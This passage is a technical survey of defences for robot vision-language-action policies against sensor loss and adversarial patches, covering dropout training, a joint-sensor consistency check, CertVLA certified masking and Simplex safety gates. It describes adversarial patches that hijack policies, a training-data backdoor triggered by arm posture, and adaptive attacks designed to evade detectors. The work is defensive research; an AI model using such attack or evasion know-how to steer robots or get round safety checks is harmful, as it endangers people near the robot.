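Hiding sensors during training is an older and simpler way to try to make a policy use its redundant sensors. *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation* (Liu, Siravuru and colleagues, 2017) introduced Sensor Dropout so that end-to-end driving policies in a racing game could cope when some of their sensors failed. In recent tests on robot arms, however, choosing the hidden sensor at random has worked badly.

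*Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss* (Shikada, Osamura and colleagues, 2026) compared random and targeted dropout on a real two-armed robot that receives camera images, motor currents and an instruction. The targeted method measures how much of the network's attention goes to each type of input, and hides the dominant type in up to 60% of training samples. The training objective also rewards evenly spread attention. In the vision-loss test, all the cameras went blank together in a random 10% of queries.

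| Training | Normal conditions | Intermittent vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| no dropout | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| random dropout | 4 of 30 | not tested |

After random dropout, 95% of the attention still went to vision, compared with 37% after the targeted version. This does not prove that targeting made the difference, because the random version also lacked the term that rewards even attention, and that term had already brought vision's share down to 37% before any dropout began. Shikada and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. They also made only five attempts at each of six tasks. The targeted policy never closed a zipper, while the ordinary one did so in three of five attempts.

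Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap in simulation. On three two-armed tasks, a policy trained without masking succeeded 23.7% of the time, and generic modality dropout raised this only to 24.1%. Their method reached 64.0%. During training, it randomly hides both wrist cameras together, the whole instruction, and some of the internal slots from which the network reads out its movements, but it always keeps the head camera visible. Hiding only the cameras gave 34.0%, so most of the improvement depended on the combination. On a real robot with unfamiliar objects nearby, success rose from 12.5% to 61.1%, but Cheng and colleagues did not report tests in which the robot lost a camera.

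Which camera to hide is not settled either. *MaskVLA* (2026) randomly hides the main camera of an OpenVLA-OFT policy so that the policy uses the wrist views more. When Cheng and colleagues hid the head camera instead of the wrist cameras, their result fell from 64.0% to 37.0%, because the wrist cameras often could not see where an object had to go. In the Cosmos audit, the policy depended almost completely on the wrist camera, which would suggest hiding that one. The right choice probably varies with the robot, its tasks and what the policy already relies on.

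### Blackouts, distractors and attackers

The camera tests above used blackouts, occlusion, displaced views and distracting objects, but no patterns optimised against the policy like those in the patch attacks. Success under one kind of disturbance does not predict success under the other. A blackout removes all the information from a camera, while an optimised patch may leave most of the image intact and still push the arm in a particular direction. π0.5 succeeded in 75% of episodes with the adversarial tablecloth in its wrist view, while the public version in the masking comparison failed every time its wrist image was black. The blackout was the harsher test there, but a small patch visible to both cameras could defeat a policy that copes well with losing either one.

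Training against random corruption leaves a similar gap. Evidence-gated regularization places rectangles of noise at random positions on images, but an attacker can choose a different corruption. The method's success rates are averages over the disturbances the researchers tried. By contrast, Su and Shahrampour's trimmed mean limits the effect of anything faulty computers send, as long as few enough computers are faulty.

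## Checking the camera against the robot's joint sensors

Ordinary training does not reliably teach a policy to compare its sensors, but a separate program can compare them while the robot works. A printed patch can alter the scene camera's image but not a robot arm's joint angles. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) presents a defence based on this difference. The defence requires no retraining of the policy and no examples of attacks.

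The defence relies on many patches interfering with how the model locates the robot's arm. EDPA patches tended to look like robot arms. *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains this by arguing that a VLA model must find its own arm in the image before it can plan a movement, so a patch that resembles an arm gives every movement the wrong starting point. Even a plain picture of an arm disrupted policies more than several optimised patches did. Wang and colleagues found that some patches add arm-like features to the image, while the VLA-Hijack patch mainly weakens the features of the real arm. Both effects change where the model's features place the arm, and a program can check that place against the joint angles.

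### How the check works

1. **Predict where the arm should appear.** The program takes points on the surface of the wrist, palm and gripper from the manufacturer's 3D model. The joint angles give each point's position in space, and the camera's calibration gives the place in the image where it should appear.

2. **Find where the model's features place it.** The policy's vision encoder divides the image into a grid and computes features for each cell. The program compares these with statistics from clean images, one set for cells that show the arm and one for the background. The better a cell fits the arm statistics relative to the background, the more weight it gets. The weights add up to 1.

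3. **Measure the distance between them.** For each cell k, the program takes the weight wₖ and the distance dₖ to the nearest cell where the arm should be. The score is

D = √(Σ wₖdₖ²)

4. **Mask the suspicious cells.** If D exceeds a threshold, the program works out which parts of the image raise it most, leaving out the area where the arm should be. It blocks those cells step by step, so that the rest of the encoder cannot use them, until D falls below the threshold or the program reaches a limit on blocked cells.

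If all the weight lies where the joint angles place the arm, D is zero. If a tenth of the weight moves to a patch ten cells away, D is √(0.1 × 10²), or about 3.2 cells. D also rises when an attack weakens the real arm's features, because the weights must add up to 1, so some of the weight moves elsewhere.

### Detection and recovery

Wang and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They then ran 100 episodes per LIBERO suite with and without the defence. The table shows averages over the four suites.

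| Model and attack | AUROC | Success without defence | Success with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, none | – | 68% | 68% |
| OpenVLA, VLA-Hijack | 0.992 | 2% | 62% |
| OpenVLA, EDPA | 0.995 | under 1% | 62% |
| OpenVLA, image of a second arm | 0.974 | 4% | 60% |
| π0, none | – | 92% | 92% |
| π0, VLA-Hijack | 0.998 | 21% | 89% |
| π0, EDPA | 0.998 | 82% | 92% |
| π0, image of a second arm | 0.950 | 45% | 83% |

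Five other patches gave similar results on OpenVLA, with success rates of 0–5% without the defence and 60–65% with it. OpenVLA receives no joint readings, so the defence lets it benefit from a sensor it was never trained to use.

The image of a second arm is the best evidence that the joint readings matter. It looks natural, and the best of five image-only detectors reached an AUROC of only 0.781 against it on OpenVLA and 0.713 on π0. Against the optimised patches, one of those detectors nearly matched the joint check on OpenVLA and slightly outperformed it on π0.

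Wang and colleagues added random noise patches to clean images and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of these images raised false alarms. The program then detected 97.8% of attacked images on OpenVLA and 93.8% on π0, with false alarms on 1.7% and 0.9% of clean images. OpenVLA's false alarm rate on the Long suite was 2.3%, which would mean about a dozen false alarms in an episode of 500 images. These apparently do little harm, since the task success rate without an attack hardly changed.

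The detector also worked without adjustment when the lighting and background changed, with an AUROC of at least 0.905 in every suite. Turning the camera makes the calibration wrong, and the detector picked up a turn of 5 degrees with an AUROC of about 0.95. This can help find a camera that someone has knocked, but the same alarm would lead the program to mask parts of a genuine image.

The real-robot test used one arm, one task and one existing type of patch. The robot had to pick up a yellow duck and put it in a blue bowl.

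| Condition | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| no patch | 19 of 20 |
| patch, no defence | 5 of 20 |
| patch, with defence | 16 of 20 |

The program detected the patch in all 20 defended attempts. The improvement is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but it is little evidence of how well the defense would work on other tasks or against other patches.

### A second defence that uses the arm's position

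*RECLAIM* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also uses joint readings to project the arm into the image. It examines the model's attention, the weight its network gives to each part of the image. The arm normally attracts attention, so *RECLAIM* discounts attention there and treats persistent attention elsewhere as suspicious. It then tries edits such as greying or blurring the suspicious region, and favours those that reduce attention to that region and make the model's next action more certain.

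Against a patch that made OpenVLA fail every time, this raised success to 52.9%. PAD, an image-only defence, reached 40.8%. The arm's position seems to have contributed little to the difference, because removing the discount lowered success by only 2.5 percentage points. But other steps still used the projected arm in that test, so the test probably understates how much the arm's position contributed.

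RECLAIM also has greater drawbacks in normal use. Without a patch, success on the Long suite fell from 10 of 20 episodes to 6. That drop alone could be chance, but success on Long also fell by 25 percentage points in 60 episodes with plain grey patches, and by the same amount in 60 episodes with scrambled ones. The full search for an edit runs every 20 steps and takes 5.9 seconds, which is workable in a simulator but may be too long for a moving robot.

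### Attacks designed to evade the check

An attacker who knows about the joint check can try to design a patch around it. Wang and colleagues tested two such attacks on OpenVLA in the Spatial suite. In the first, the patch had to leave the real arm's features intact. As the researchers enforced this more strictly, the patch did less damage, until it was about as harmful as random noise. In the second, the attacker knew the whole detection method and tried to keep D low. Patches that still disrupted the robot remained detectable, and those that avoided detection did little more damage than random noise.

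These results support the idea that this kind of patch works by disturbing the model's perception of the arm. But both attacks were variants of one earlier attack, and a cleverer attacker might find a patch unlike either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. They concluded that nobody can automate such tests, because each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

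*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks substantially bypassed existing patch defences but left PAD largely unaffected. The joint-sensor check may be similarly robust, but unlike a certified defence, it has no proof that covers untested patches.

### Attacks that leave the arm's appearance intact

Joint angles cannot locate a cup that the arm isn't touching, so D would stay low if an attack made the model misjudge the cup's position but left the arm's features unchanged. Wang and colleagues concede this, but argue that such attacks may need detailed knowledge of the task and its objects, and so may not transfer well to other tasks. This argument is reasonable for a patch meant to work on many robots, but less reassuring for a robot that repeats one job, since an attacker could learn the job.

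They also did not test the patch that Liu, Lin and colleagues placed beneath an object in view of both cameras, or the patterned tablecloth. The check, as described, uses a fixed calibration between the robot's base and the camera. This works for a scene camera but not for a wrist camera, which moves with the arm.

A patch close to the arm should be harder to detect because D depends on distance, but the AUROC stayed above 0.90 for patches one to three cells away. A patch on the arm itself could be a bigger problem, because any cell inside the predicted area has a distance of zero and the program never masks that area. The published placement test starts one cell outside the predicted area, so it doesn't cover this case.

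### Can the robot trust its joint sensors?

Odd-one-out training needed a third source to determine which of two conflicting sources was wrong. Wang and colleagues instead assume the joint readings are genuine, so if a joint sensor gave false readings, their program would mask parts of a correct image.

Their assumption holds for printed patches but not for all attacks. Yedla Ravi and Ray (2025), in *Steering into Danger*, used an external magnetic field to make a position sensor in a bench-mounted steering system report the wrong angle. The motor then turned the steering to the wrong position. An attacker would have to get equipment close to the sensor, which is much harder than putting a printed sheet on a table.

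Someone with access to the robot's data has an easier task. In *Affine Transformation-based Perfectly Undetectable False Data Injection Attacks*, Ueda and Blevins (2024) altered the data on the communication line of a real six-jointed arm. The arm followed a scaled, mirrored or skewed path, while the error its users could see looked much the same as in normal operation.

Gualandi and Papadopoulos (2026), in *From Passive Monitoring to Active Defence*, simulated an attacker who falsified only the joint readings of a three-metre arm. The attacker moved the arm's hand up to 3.7 metres from the position it was supposed to hold, without triggering a standard detector. The paper's defence predicts the arm's state from its commands alone for a period, and weakens the commands as this prediction diverges from the sensor-based estimate. This reduced the largest displacement to 1.5 metres, which is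 still dangerous near people.

Accurate joint readings can be part of an attack. In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) poisoned the training data so that policies failed when the arm started in a particular posture. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. The camera and the joint sensors would agree about that posture, so a consistency check would not detect the attack.

Researchers have studied attacks on joint sensors much less than attacks on cameras. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) found that only 4 of its 58 attack records directly cover a robot's joint readings, position or internal description of the world. The small number of known attacks is therefore only weak evidence that joint sensors are safe.

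A checking program can work without a trusted sensor chosen in advance. In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017) tested such a program on a small wheeled robot with a wheel encoder, a LiDAR and an indoor positioning system. The program considers several hypotheses about which sensors are uncompromised. For each one, it predicts the robot's next state from its commands and compares the prediction with readings from the sensors assumed to be uncompromised. It then accepts the hypothesis that fits best.

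The program identified the corrupt sensors even when they were two of the three, with average error rates below 1%. This doesn't contradict the theorems' limit of one half, which assumes the worst possible attacker. In these tests, the robot started from a known state, and the false readings were mostly fixed errors or blocked signals, not a coordinated imitation of a plausible movement.

### Repairing a faulty sensor from outside the policy

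The programs above use a model of the robot's body or motion. *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail* (Ziegler, Özen and colleagues, 2026) instead models the policy, in this case one trained to walk a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2. When the robot's gyroscope reported a constant extra turning speed of 0.3 radians per second, the robot failed to walk properly in all 16 episodes. The researchers wanted to find and repair such faults without access to the policy's internals.

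They trained a transparent surrogate, a simple model that predicts the policy's commands to the 12 joints. It splits each command into a regular walking rhythm and a correction:

correction = baseline + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₅₇

Each c is the contribution of one of the 57 inputs. The surrogate is meant to show which sensor best explains an unusual command, and it never controls the robot.

The program uses fault-free runs to learn the normal size of each correction and contribution at 20 points in the stride. It flags corrections more than two standard deviations from normal, then adds up how far each sensor's inputs push those corrections in the abnormal direction. It treats the sensor with the highest total as faulty. If that sensor's readings normally vary a lot during a stride, the program replaces them with the usual value for that point in the stride. Otherwise, it estimates a constant error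 and subtracts it. For faulty foot-contact sensors, it replaces the readings with fixed normal values.

In one example, a joint sensor in the rear left leg was off by 0.3 radians. It accounted for 49% of the abnormal correction, and repairing it raised the number of successful walks from 3 of 16 to 16 of 16. The full test covered 20 types of fault, with and without a push to the robot's body. A walk counted as successful if the robot stayed up for 20 seconds and kept close to the commanded speed.

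| Method | Successful walks |
|---|---|
| no repair | 259 of 640 |
| repair of the sensor with the most unusual readings | 248 of 640 |
| surrogate diagnosis from earlier runs | 429 of 640 |
| surrogate diagnosis during the same run | 382 of 640 |
| repair of the sensor known to be faulty | 451 of 640 |

Looking for unusual readings did not help because a push or stumble can also make a healthy sensor's readings unusual. A more complex surrogate predicted the policy's commands equally well but reached only 277 successes, so accurate predictions do not guarantee a useful diagnosis.

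Ziegler and colleagues chose some of the faults after seeing that their method did well on them. On those faults, repair based on earlier runs raised success from 92 to 219 of 288 episodes. On the rest, it raised success only from 167 to 210 of 352, which is the safer estimate of the gain because those faults weren't selected this way.

During a run, the program raised no false alarms in 64 fault-free episodes and detected a problem in 454 of the 640 faulty ones. Nearly all detections came after about 5.5 seconds, the earliest the program's rules allowed. That may be soon enough for a robot that is still walking, though badly, but it would be late for an arm under a patch attack, where a disturbance of a few seconds can cause a lasting failure.

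These errors were faults rather than attacks. They followed fixed patterns such as offsets, stuck readings and dropouts, began at the first step and affected one sensor at a time. An attacker who knew the surrogate could try to keep each correction within the normal range, much as the simulated attack on joint readings stayed below its detector's threshold.

The method also needs a regular stride to determine what value is normal at each moment, and an arm putting a duck in a bowl has no regular cycle of movement. None of the surrogate's 57 inputs is a camera image. Ziegler and colleagues have not yet tested the method on manipulation, VLA policies or a real robot.

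## Certified actions from masked copies of the image

CertVLA, a defence from August 2026, provides the proof that the joint-sensor check lacks. It creates redundancy within a single image, so it doesn't need a second sensor. A program makes copies of the image, masks a different part of each, and has the VLA model predict a movement from each copy. The masks are placed so that any patch up to a stated size fits entirely under at least one of them. At least one copy is therefore free of the patch, although the program doesn't know which.

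### Covering every possible patch

The method began with image classifiers, which give an image a label such as "dog". *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) showed how to cover every possible patch with a limited number of masks.

Suppose an image is a single row of six pixels and the patch is two pixels wide. Three masks, each three pixels wide, are enough if they cover pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 4–6. Wherever the patch lies, one of them hides it completely. In general, masks of width M placed s pixels apart cover every patch of width P if

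P ≤ M − s + 1

For a square image, the program applies the same rule to rows and columns. With eight mask positions in each direction, an image 224 pixels wide and a patch 38 pixels wide, the formulas of Xiang and colleagues give 64 masks, each 61 pixels wide. Each mask hides 7.4% of the image to remove a patch that fills 2.9%. Using fewer masks would reduce computing time, but each would have to be larger and hide more of the scene.

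### How PatchCleanser settles a disagreement

Suppose a patch on a photo of a dog makes the classifier output "cat". PatchCleanser first classifies copies of the photo, each with a different mask applied. If the photo has no patch, the labels usually agree and PatchCleanser outputs that label. If it has a patch, the copy whose mask covers the patch is labeled "dog", but most copies still show part of the patch and may be labeled "cat", so a majority vote could give the wrong answer.

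The program therefore takes each copy that disagrees with the majority and adds a second mask, trying every mask in turn. The "dog" copy contains no patch, so its label stays "dog" each time. If the patch causes another copy to be labeled "fox", one of the second masks will cover the patch and change the label, so the program discards "fox".

This method always gives the right label if the classifier labels the clean photo correctly under every pair of masks. A tester can check that condition on a labelled photo by trying all the pairs. If the photo passes, no patch within the size limit can change the output. On ImageNet, a standard set of photos in 1,000 categories, 62.1% of test images passed for a square patch filling 2% of the image, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier method. Accuracy without an attack was 83.9%, less than a point below the undefended classifier.

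*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images with several labels, and *CertMask* (2025) reduces the computation needed to certify a label by placing the masks more efficiently.

### From matching labels to similar movements

Labels can be checked for an exact match, but two predicted movements would almost never pass that check, because hiding a corner of the table may shift the prediction by a millimetre even without an attack. A single fixed tolerance wouldn't work well either, since hiding the gripper usually changes the prediction more than hiding an empty part of the table.

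CertVLA therefore uses clean data to measure how much each pair of masks normally changes the predicted action chunk. For a first mask i and a second mask j, Qᵢⱼ is a level that 95% of these normal changes stay below. While the robot works, the program computes the score

zᵢⱼ = (difference between the chunk with mask i and the chunk with masks i and j) / Qᵢⱼ

At every query it then takes these steps:

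1. It predicts an action chunk from the image with one mask.
2. It adds every second mask in turn and predicts again.
3. It accepts the chunk from step 1 only if every score is at most τ, a tolerance set in advance.
4. If no first mask passes, it falls back on an uncertified chunk.

Suppose τ is 2. If a second mask normally changes the movement by up to 2 millimetres and now changes it by 3, the score is 1.5 and the pair passes. If a different second mask normally changes it by up to 0.5 millimetres and now changes it by 1.5, the score is 3 and the pair fails, and one failure is enough to reject the first mask.

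A run is certified only if every query passes, which is hard to achieve on long tasks. A 400-step run with chunks of eight actions has 50 queries. If each query independently passed 99% of the time, only about 61% of such runs would be certified.

### What the certificate proves

Suppose the program accepts the chunk predicted with mask i. One of the second masks, j, covers the whole patch. The image with both masks contains nothing from the attacker, so the model predicts the same chunk it would predict from the clean scene with those two masks. The program accepts a chunk only if it is close to the prediction under every second mask, so the accepted chunk is close to the prediction under j.

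A certified action is therefore close to one the model predicts with the patch masked out. This holds whatever the patch looks like and however the attacker designed it, even if it moves between queries. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), for example, presents natural-looking patches that steer a robot towards an action the attacker chose. An image-based detector might miss such a patch, but the proof covers it as it does any other patch of the same size.

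The attacker can still shift each action within the tolerance. That tolerance is largest for the mask pairs that normally change the movement most, so a patch near the object the robot is handling may let the attacker shift the action further than a patch in an empty corner would.

The proof also compares the action with a prediction from a partly hidden image, which may itself be wrong. If the masks hide a cup, the model may consistently reach for the wrong place. The proof guarantees task success only if the robot completes the task in every run where each executed chunk stays within the tolerance of an attack-free, double-masked prediction. CertVLA tests whether policies still work under random single and double masks. This is useful evidence, but it can only sample the combinations of small deviations an attacker might choose, and the condition must hold for all of them. PatchCleanser's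 condition is much easier to verify because each photo has a finite number of mask pairs. A certified action may also be physically unsafe, so the movement itself needs a separate check.

PatchCleanser's certificates come from labelled test photos, so they estimate how often the defence will hold but don't guarantee the result for a new photo. CertVLA tests each image as it arrives, whether or not it contains a patch. *MRCert* (2026) later developed classifier certificates that also apply to images that arrive already patched.

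### Results on LIBERO and a real arm

The researchers tested CertVLA against printed-style patches and adversarial textures on objects. The patches came from the early OpenVLA attack by Wang and colleagues and the transferable attack by Lu and colleagues. In the table, "defended" is the share of episodes that succeeded with CertVLA running, and "certified" is the share that succeeded and passed the check at every query. All figures are averages over the four LIBERO suites.

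| Model | Patch, defended | Patch, certified | Texture, defended | Texture, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained with masks | 94% | 82.5% | 70.25% | 56.25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94% | 94% | 78% | 76.75% |
| π0 | 83.5% | 61.75% | 84% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.75% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

Every successful OpenVLA-OFT episode under the patch attacks was certified. With π0, about a quarter of the successes included at least one query that failed the certification check. The gap between success and certification was widest on the Spatial suite, where π0 succeeded in 82% of episodes but only 36% were certified. Texture attacks were hardest for the OpenVLA models on Long tasks, where the success rate with the defense was 37% for OpenVLA and 40% for OpenVLA-OFT.

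The OpenVLA result reflects the effect of retraining as well as masking. The original model averages only 76.5% on LIBERO without any attack, so retraining must have improved the policy itself.

CertVLA's certified success rate of 94% measures success under the attacks that the researchers ran, so a different patch of the permitted size could push it lower by making more queries fail the check or leading the robot into harder situations. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy, by contrast, is a lower limit for its test photos that holds for any patch of the permitted size. The placement of the patch may matter too. In their own LIBERO tests, Lu and colleagues chose positions that didn't hide any objects. A mask over such a patch removes little that the policy needs, but if the patch were beneath the cup, the mask would remove the cup as well.

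On a real arm with a scene camera and a wrist camera, π0.5 made ten attempts at a pick-and-place task in each condition.

| Condition | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| no patch | 9 of 10 |
| patch, no defence | 4 of 10 |
| patch, with CertVLA | 6 of 10 |
| patch, with CertVLA, certified throughout | 3 of 10 |

Six successes instead of four could easily be due to chance. The test shows that the method can run on a real robot and sometimes certify a whole task, but it is weak evidence that the defence restores performance there.

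### Computing time and calibration

With 64 masks, checking one first mask takes 64 predictions, one with that mask alone and 63 with each of the other masks added in turn. In the worst case, the program must try every first mask, which takes 64 × 64 = 4,096 predictions, or 2,080 if it reuses results, since the order of two masks makes no difference.

π0 needs 73 milliseconds for a query with three images, so 64 predictions in sequence would take 4.7 seconds and 2,080 would take about two and a half minutes. In the tests of Wu and colleagues, an eight-action chunk of OpenVLA-OFT lasts 0.4 seconds. A simulator can wait for the next chunk, but people or objects around a real arm might move while it pauses. Processing many copies at once on several graphics cards would shorten the delay. For labels, Xiang and colleagues also describe a variant whose worst-case number of predictions grows in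 proportion to the number of masks instead of its square, with slightly lower accuracy on clean images.

Defences without a certificate can be slow too. RECLAIM, the attention-based defence by Zhu and colleagues, takes an average of 0.55 seconds per control step, although that is 77% less than the accelerated version of PAD they compared it with.

To set the tolerance τ, the program first takes each clean calibration run and finds the smallest tolerance that would have certified the whole run. The designer then chooses α, the share of clean runs that may go uncertified, which determines τ. The main experiments used α = 0.5, so the calibration guarantees certificates for only about half of clean runs. A smaller α would certify more runs, but it would also raise τ and let the attacker shift each action further.

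The certified rates in simulation were well above one half. With a reasonably large calibration set, this procedure should certify only close to half of new clean runs that resemble the calibration runs, and an attack shouldn't make certification easier. The calibration runs may therefore have been harder or more varied than the test episodes. The certificates are still valid because the proof holds for any τ, but such a difference makes the rate on another robot hard to predict.

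### Patch size and the wrist camera

One set of CertVLA tests used a fixed certified patch width of 38 pixels. A square patch of that width fills 2.9% of a 224 × 224-pixel image. Wang and colleagues tested patches that filled 3–10% of the image and found that larger ones caused markedly more failures. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* uses 50-pixel patches, which a certificate for 38 pixels doesn't cover.

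A designer can choose a higher limit on patch size, but CertVLA's certified and defended success both fell as that limit rose. With 64 masks, covering a patch 50 pixels wide requires masks 71 pixels wide, and two of them can hide a fifth of the image. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy on ImageNet fell similarly, from 46.1% for a patch 64 pixels wide to 20.5% for one 112 pixels wide.

Underestimating the patch's size is worse, because the program doesn't measure it. If no mask covers the whole patch, every copy may show enough of it to push its prediction in the same wrong direction. The predictions could then agree, and the program would certify a wrong action. Interval fusion fails in the same way when more sensors are corrupt than the rule allows.

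A wrist camera makes this mistake more likely. Halving the distance to a patch roughly doubles its width in the image, so a patch 38 pixels wide from 40 centimetres away is about 76 pixels wide from 20. The adversarial tablecloth filled about a third of the wrist image. A square of that area would be 129 pixels wide, and with 64 masks, each would have to be 140 pixels wide. Two such masks could hide 72% of the view.

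If both cameras see the patch, at least one combination of masks must also remove it from both images. Masking the same position in both views wouldn't guarantee this, because the patch usually appears in a different place in each. Trying every combination of positions would guarantee it, much as PatchCleanser handles two patches in one photo. But 64 positions in each view make 4,096 combinations, and the program would have to check pairs of combinations.

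### An image area or a number of sensors

The patch may affect 63 of 64 masked copies, so if each copy counted as a sensor, the usual limit of fewer than half corrupt would rule this method out. Masking avoids the limit because the copies fail in a known way. The attacker can corrupt only one small area, and the program can produce a new copy with any part of that area removed, which it could not do with independent sensors.

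The restriction to one area also explains why CertVLA's budget of 1,444 pixels, a square 38 pixels wide, is so much larger than MMCert's. MMCert allows at most 31 altered pixels in each input, but the attacker can choose them anywhere. Two separate patches can break CertVLA's assumption even if their combined area is smaller than that square. When Xiang and colleagues adapted PatchCleanser to two patches, each covering 1% of the image, certified accuracy on a sample of ImageNet photos was 45.8%, compared with 63.2% for one patch covering 2%.

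An area budget suits printed patches. It can protect a robot with a single camera, and it can cover a small patch in view of two cameras, which would be two corrupt sensors under a sensor count. It doesn't help when a laser overexposes the whole image, because any mask large enough to remove the attack would hide the whole image from the policy. Under a sensor count, the laser corrupts one camera, however much of the image is lost, but the robot needs enough other sensors to work without that camera.

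## A verified safety check between the policy and the motors

CertVLA can prove that an action is close to one the policy would predict with the patch hidden, but that action may still be unsafe. A runtime gate checks the movement each proposed action would cause, and admits, changes or blocks the action before it reaches the motors. This doesn't require proving anything about the policy's neural network.

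### The Simplex design

Many such gates follow an older design from control engineering called Simplex. A capable but unverified controller proposes commands, a decision program checks them, and a simple, verified controller takes over if a check fails. For a robot arm, this fallback might only stop the arm and hold it still, which makes it simple enough for engineers to verify.

The gate should admit a command only if the fallback could still prevent harm after the command has run. Suppose an arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 10 centimetres to stop. If each command lasts 0.05 seconds, the arm covers 5 centimetres before the next check. If the gate admits a command when the arm is 12 centimetres from the person, only 7 centimetres remain at the next check, and the fallback can no longer stop the arm in time.

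In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend Simplex for robots built on large general-purpose networks, including VLA models. They also warn that perception errors carry over into the explicit description of the world that later checks rely on. A verified gate can allow a dangerous movement if it has the wrong position for an obstacle.

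### Perception Simplex

In *Perception Simplex* (2022), Bansal, Kim and colleagues applied the Simplex idea to obstacle detection in self-driving cars. They reviewed four fatal crashes with published investigation reports. In three, the software did not detect the obstacle. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person.

The design has two layers. The mission layer, Baidu Apollo, drives the car. The safety layer runs Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that finds obstacles from the geometry of a LiDAR scan, without a neural network. It does not classify them, because a car has to avoid a solid object whatever it is. If the safety layer finds an obstacle that Apollo missed, and the car could hit it within the time it needs to stop, the car brakes.

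A rotating LiDAR has lasers stacked vertically, so each direction gives a column of points that starts on the road near the car. On a flat road, the line from one point to the next is level, but at an upright obstacle it turns upwards. The algorithm marks an obstacle where the angle changes by more than a threshold, set to 10 degrees in the tests on real data. For an upright obstacle on flat ground, Bansal and colleagues proved that it does so if and only if one of these conditions holds:

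- The obstacle is tall enough for at least two beams to hit it.
- Only one beam hits it, but the line from the last ground point to that point is steeper than the threshold.

They extended the analysis to leaning obstacles, obstacles with a gap underneath, sloping roads and small errors in measured distance.

The proof has three requirements. Every beam that hits something solid within range must return to the sensor. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it. For the LiDAR in the road data, that width is just under 18 centimetres at 75 metres. At least one beam must also hit the ground in front of the obstacle.

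The collision guarantee takes the form of a speed limit. If a is the car's braking deceleration, L the longest computing delay and D the distance within which the car must stop, the limit is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

D is the range at which the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height, minus a safety margin. Below this speed, the car always stops before hitting a stationary obstacle of at least that height, even if Apollo missed it. In the simulated tests, the obstacle was the back of a car, the braking deceleration was 7.5 metres per second squared and the delay was 0.01 seconds. This gave a limit of 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 kilometres per hour, and a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The measured delays were sometimes longer, and their worst cases add up to 0.048 seconds, which would lower the limit to about 17.4 metres per second.

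On 16 clear-weather scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 of 7,565 obstacles on a possible collision course (about 98%) as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels in the dataset and ten to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split in two. By their count, the algorithm missed no obstacles, though the inspection involved some judgement.

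The researchers simulated 2,400 runs in which a car approached another vehicle at various speeds and distances. In some runs, they deleted the vehicle from Apollo's list of detected objects. Below the speed limit, these runs ended the same way as when the car braked immediately, so the car collided only when immediate braking could not have prevented it. Above the limit, the car collided more often than it did with immediate braking.

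Bansal and colleagues studied accidental faults and excluded LiDAR spoofing and objects with extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces. Their design might still stop some physical attacks. Cao and colleagues' altered traffic cone produced ordinary LiDAR points that the neural networks failed to recognise as an obstacle, but Depth Clustering would detect the cone as long as it was tall and steep enough. Nobody seems to have tested this. Zhu and colleagues' metal-surfaced panels are harder to handle because they can hide points, which violates the requirement that every beam return. Both layers also use the same LiDAR, so the design adds a second detection method without adding a second sensor.

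### A guarantee that holds for any policy

Developers retrain VLA models often, and a safety argument that depended on the policy would have to be redone after each update. In *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) worked out the conditions under which a gate's guarantee holds regardless of what proposes the actions. They call an action viable if it breaks no safety rule and leaves the fallback able to take over. Here, "safe" means viable in this sense.

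A common approach is to test each proposed action separately. Suppose the test wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time. If the policy can propose another action after each rejection, and every proposal is unsafe, the chance that at least one gets through after k tries is

1 − (1 − 0.05)ᵏ

If a safety test wrongly passes an unsafe action 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe action passes is 40% after ten tries and 92% after 50. If the errors always coincided, retrying would make no difference. In the worst case, where they never coincided, ten tries would give a 50% chance. This failure can happen without an attacker, since many systems routinely generate several candidate actions and run the first that passes.

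Wan and colleagues instead have the gate compute the set of actions it will admit before it checks any proposal. The designer then limits ᾱ, the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. If it contains none, the policy can retry any number of times without the gate admitting an unsafe action.

No better limit is possible for a gate that must work with every policy. An unsafe proposal can get through only if it is in the set, and a policy that knew the robot's true state could always propose an unsafe action from the set if there was one. For the worst possible policy, the probability of running an unsafe proposal therefore equals the probability that the set contains an unsafe action.

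Over a whole run, the probability of breaking a safety rule is at most the sum of ᾱ over all steps, plus a term for the chance that the fallback's safety proof does not hold. This bound stays the same even if someone replaces the policy mid-run or an attacker controls it completely. A patch that takes over a VLA model's actions therefore does not weaken the guarantee, provided it doesn't also distort the sensor readings that the gate uses.

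The policy must have no route to the motors except through the gate. The gate must not relax its check when the policy reports high confidence, because a hijacked policy could always report that.

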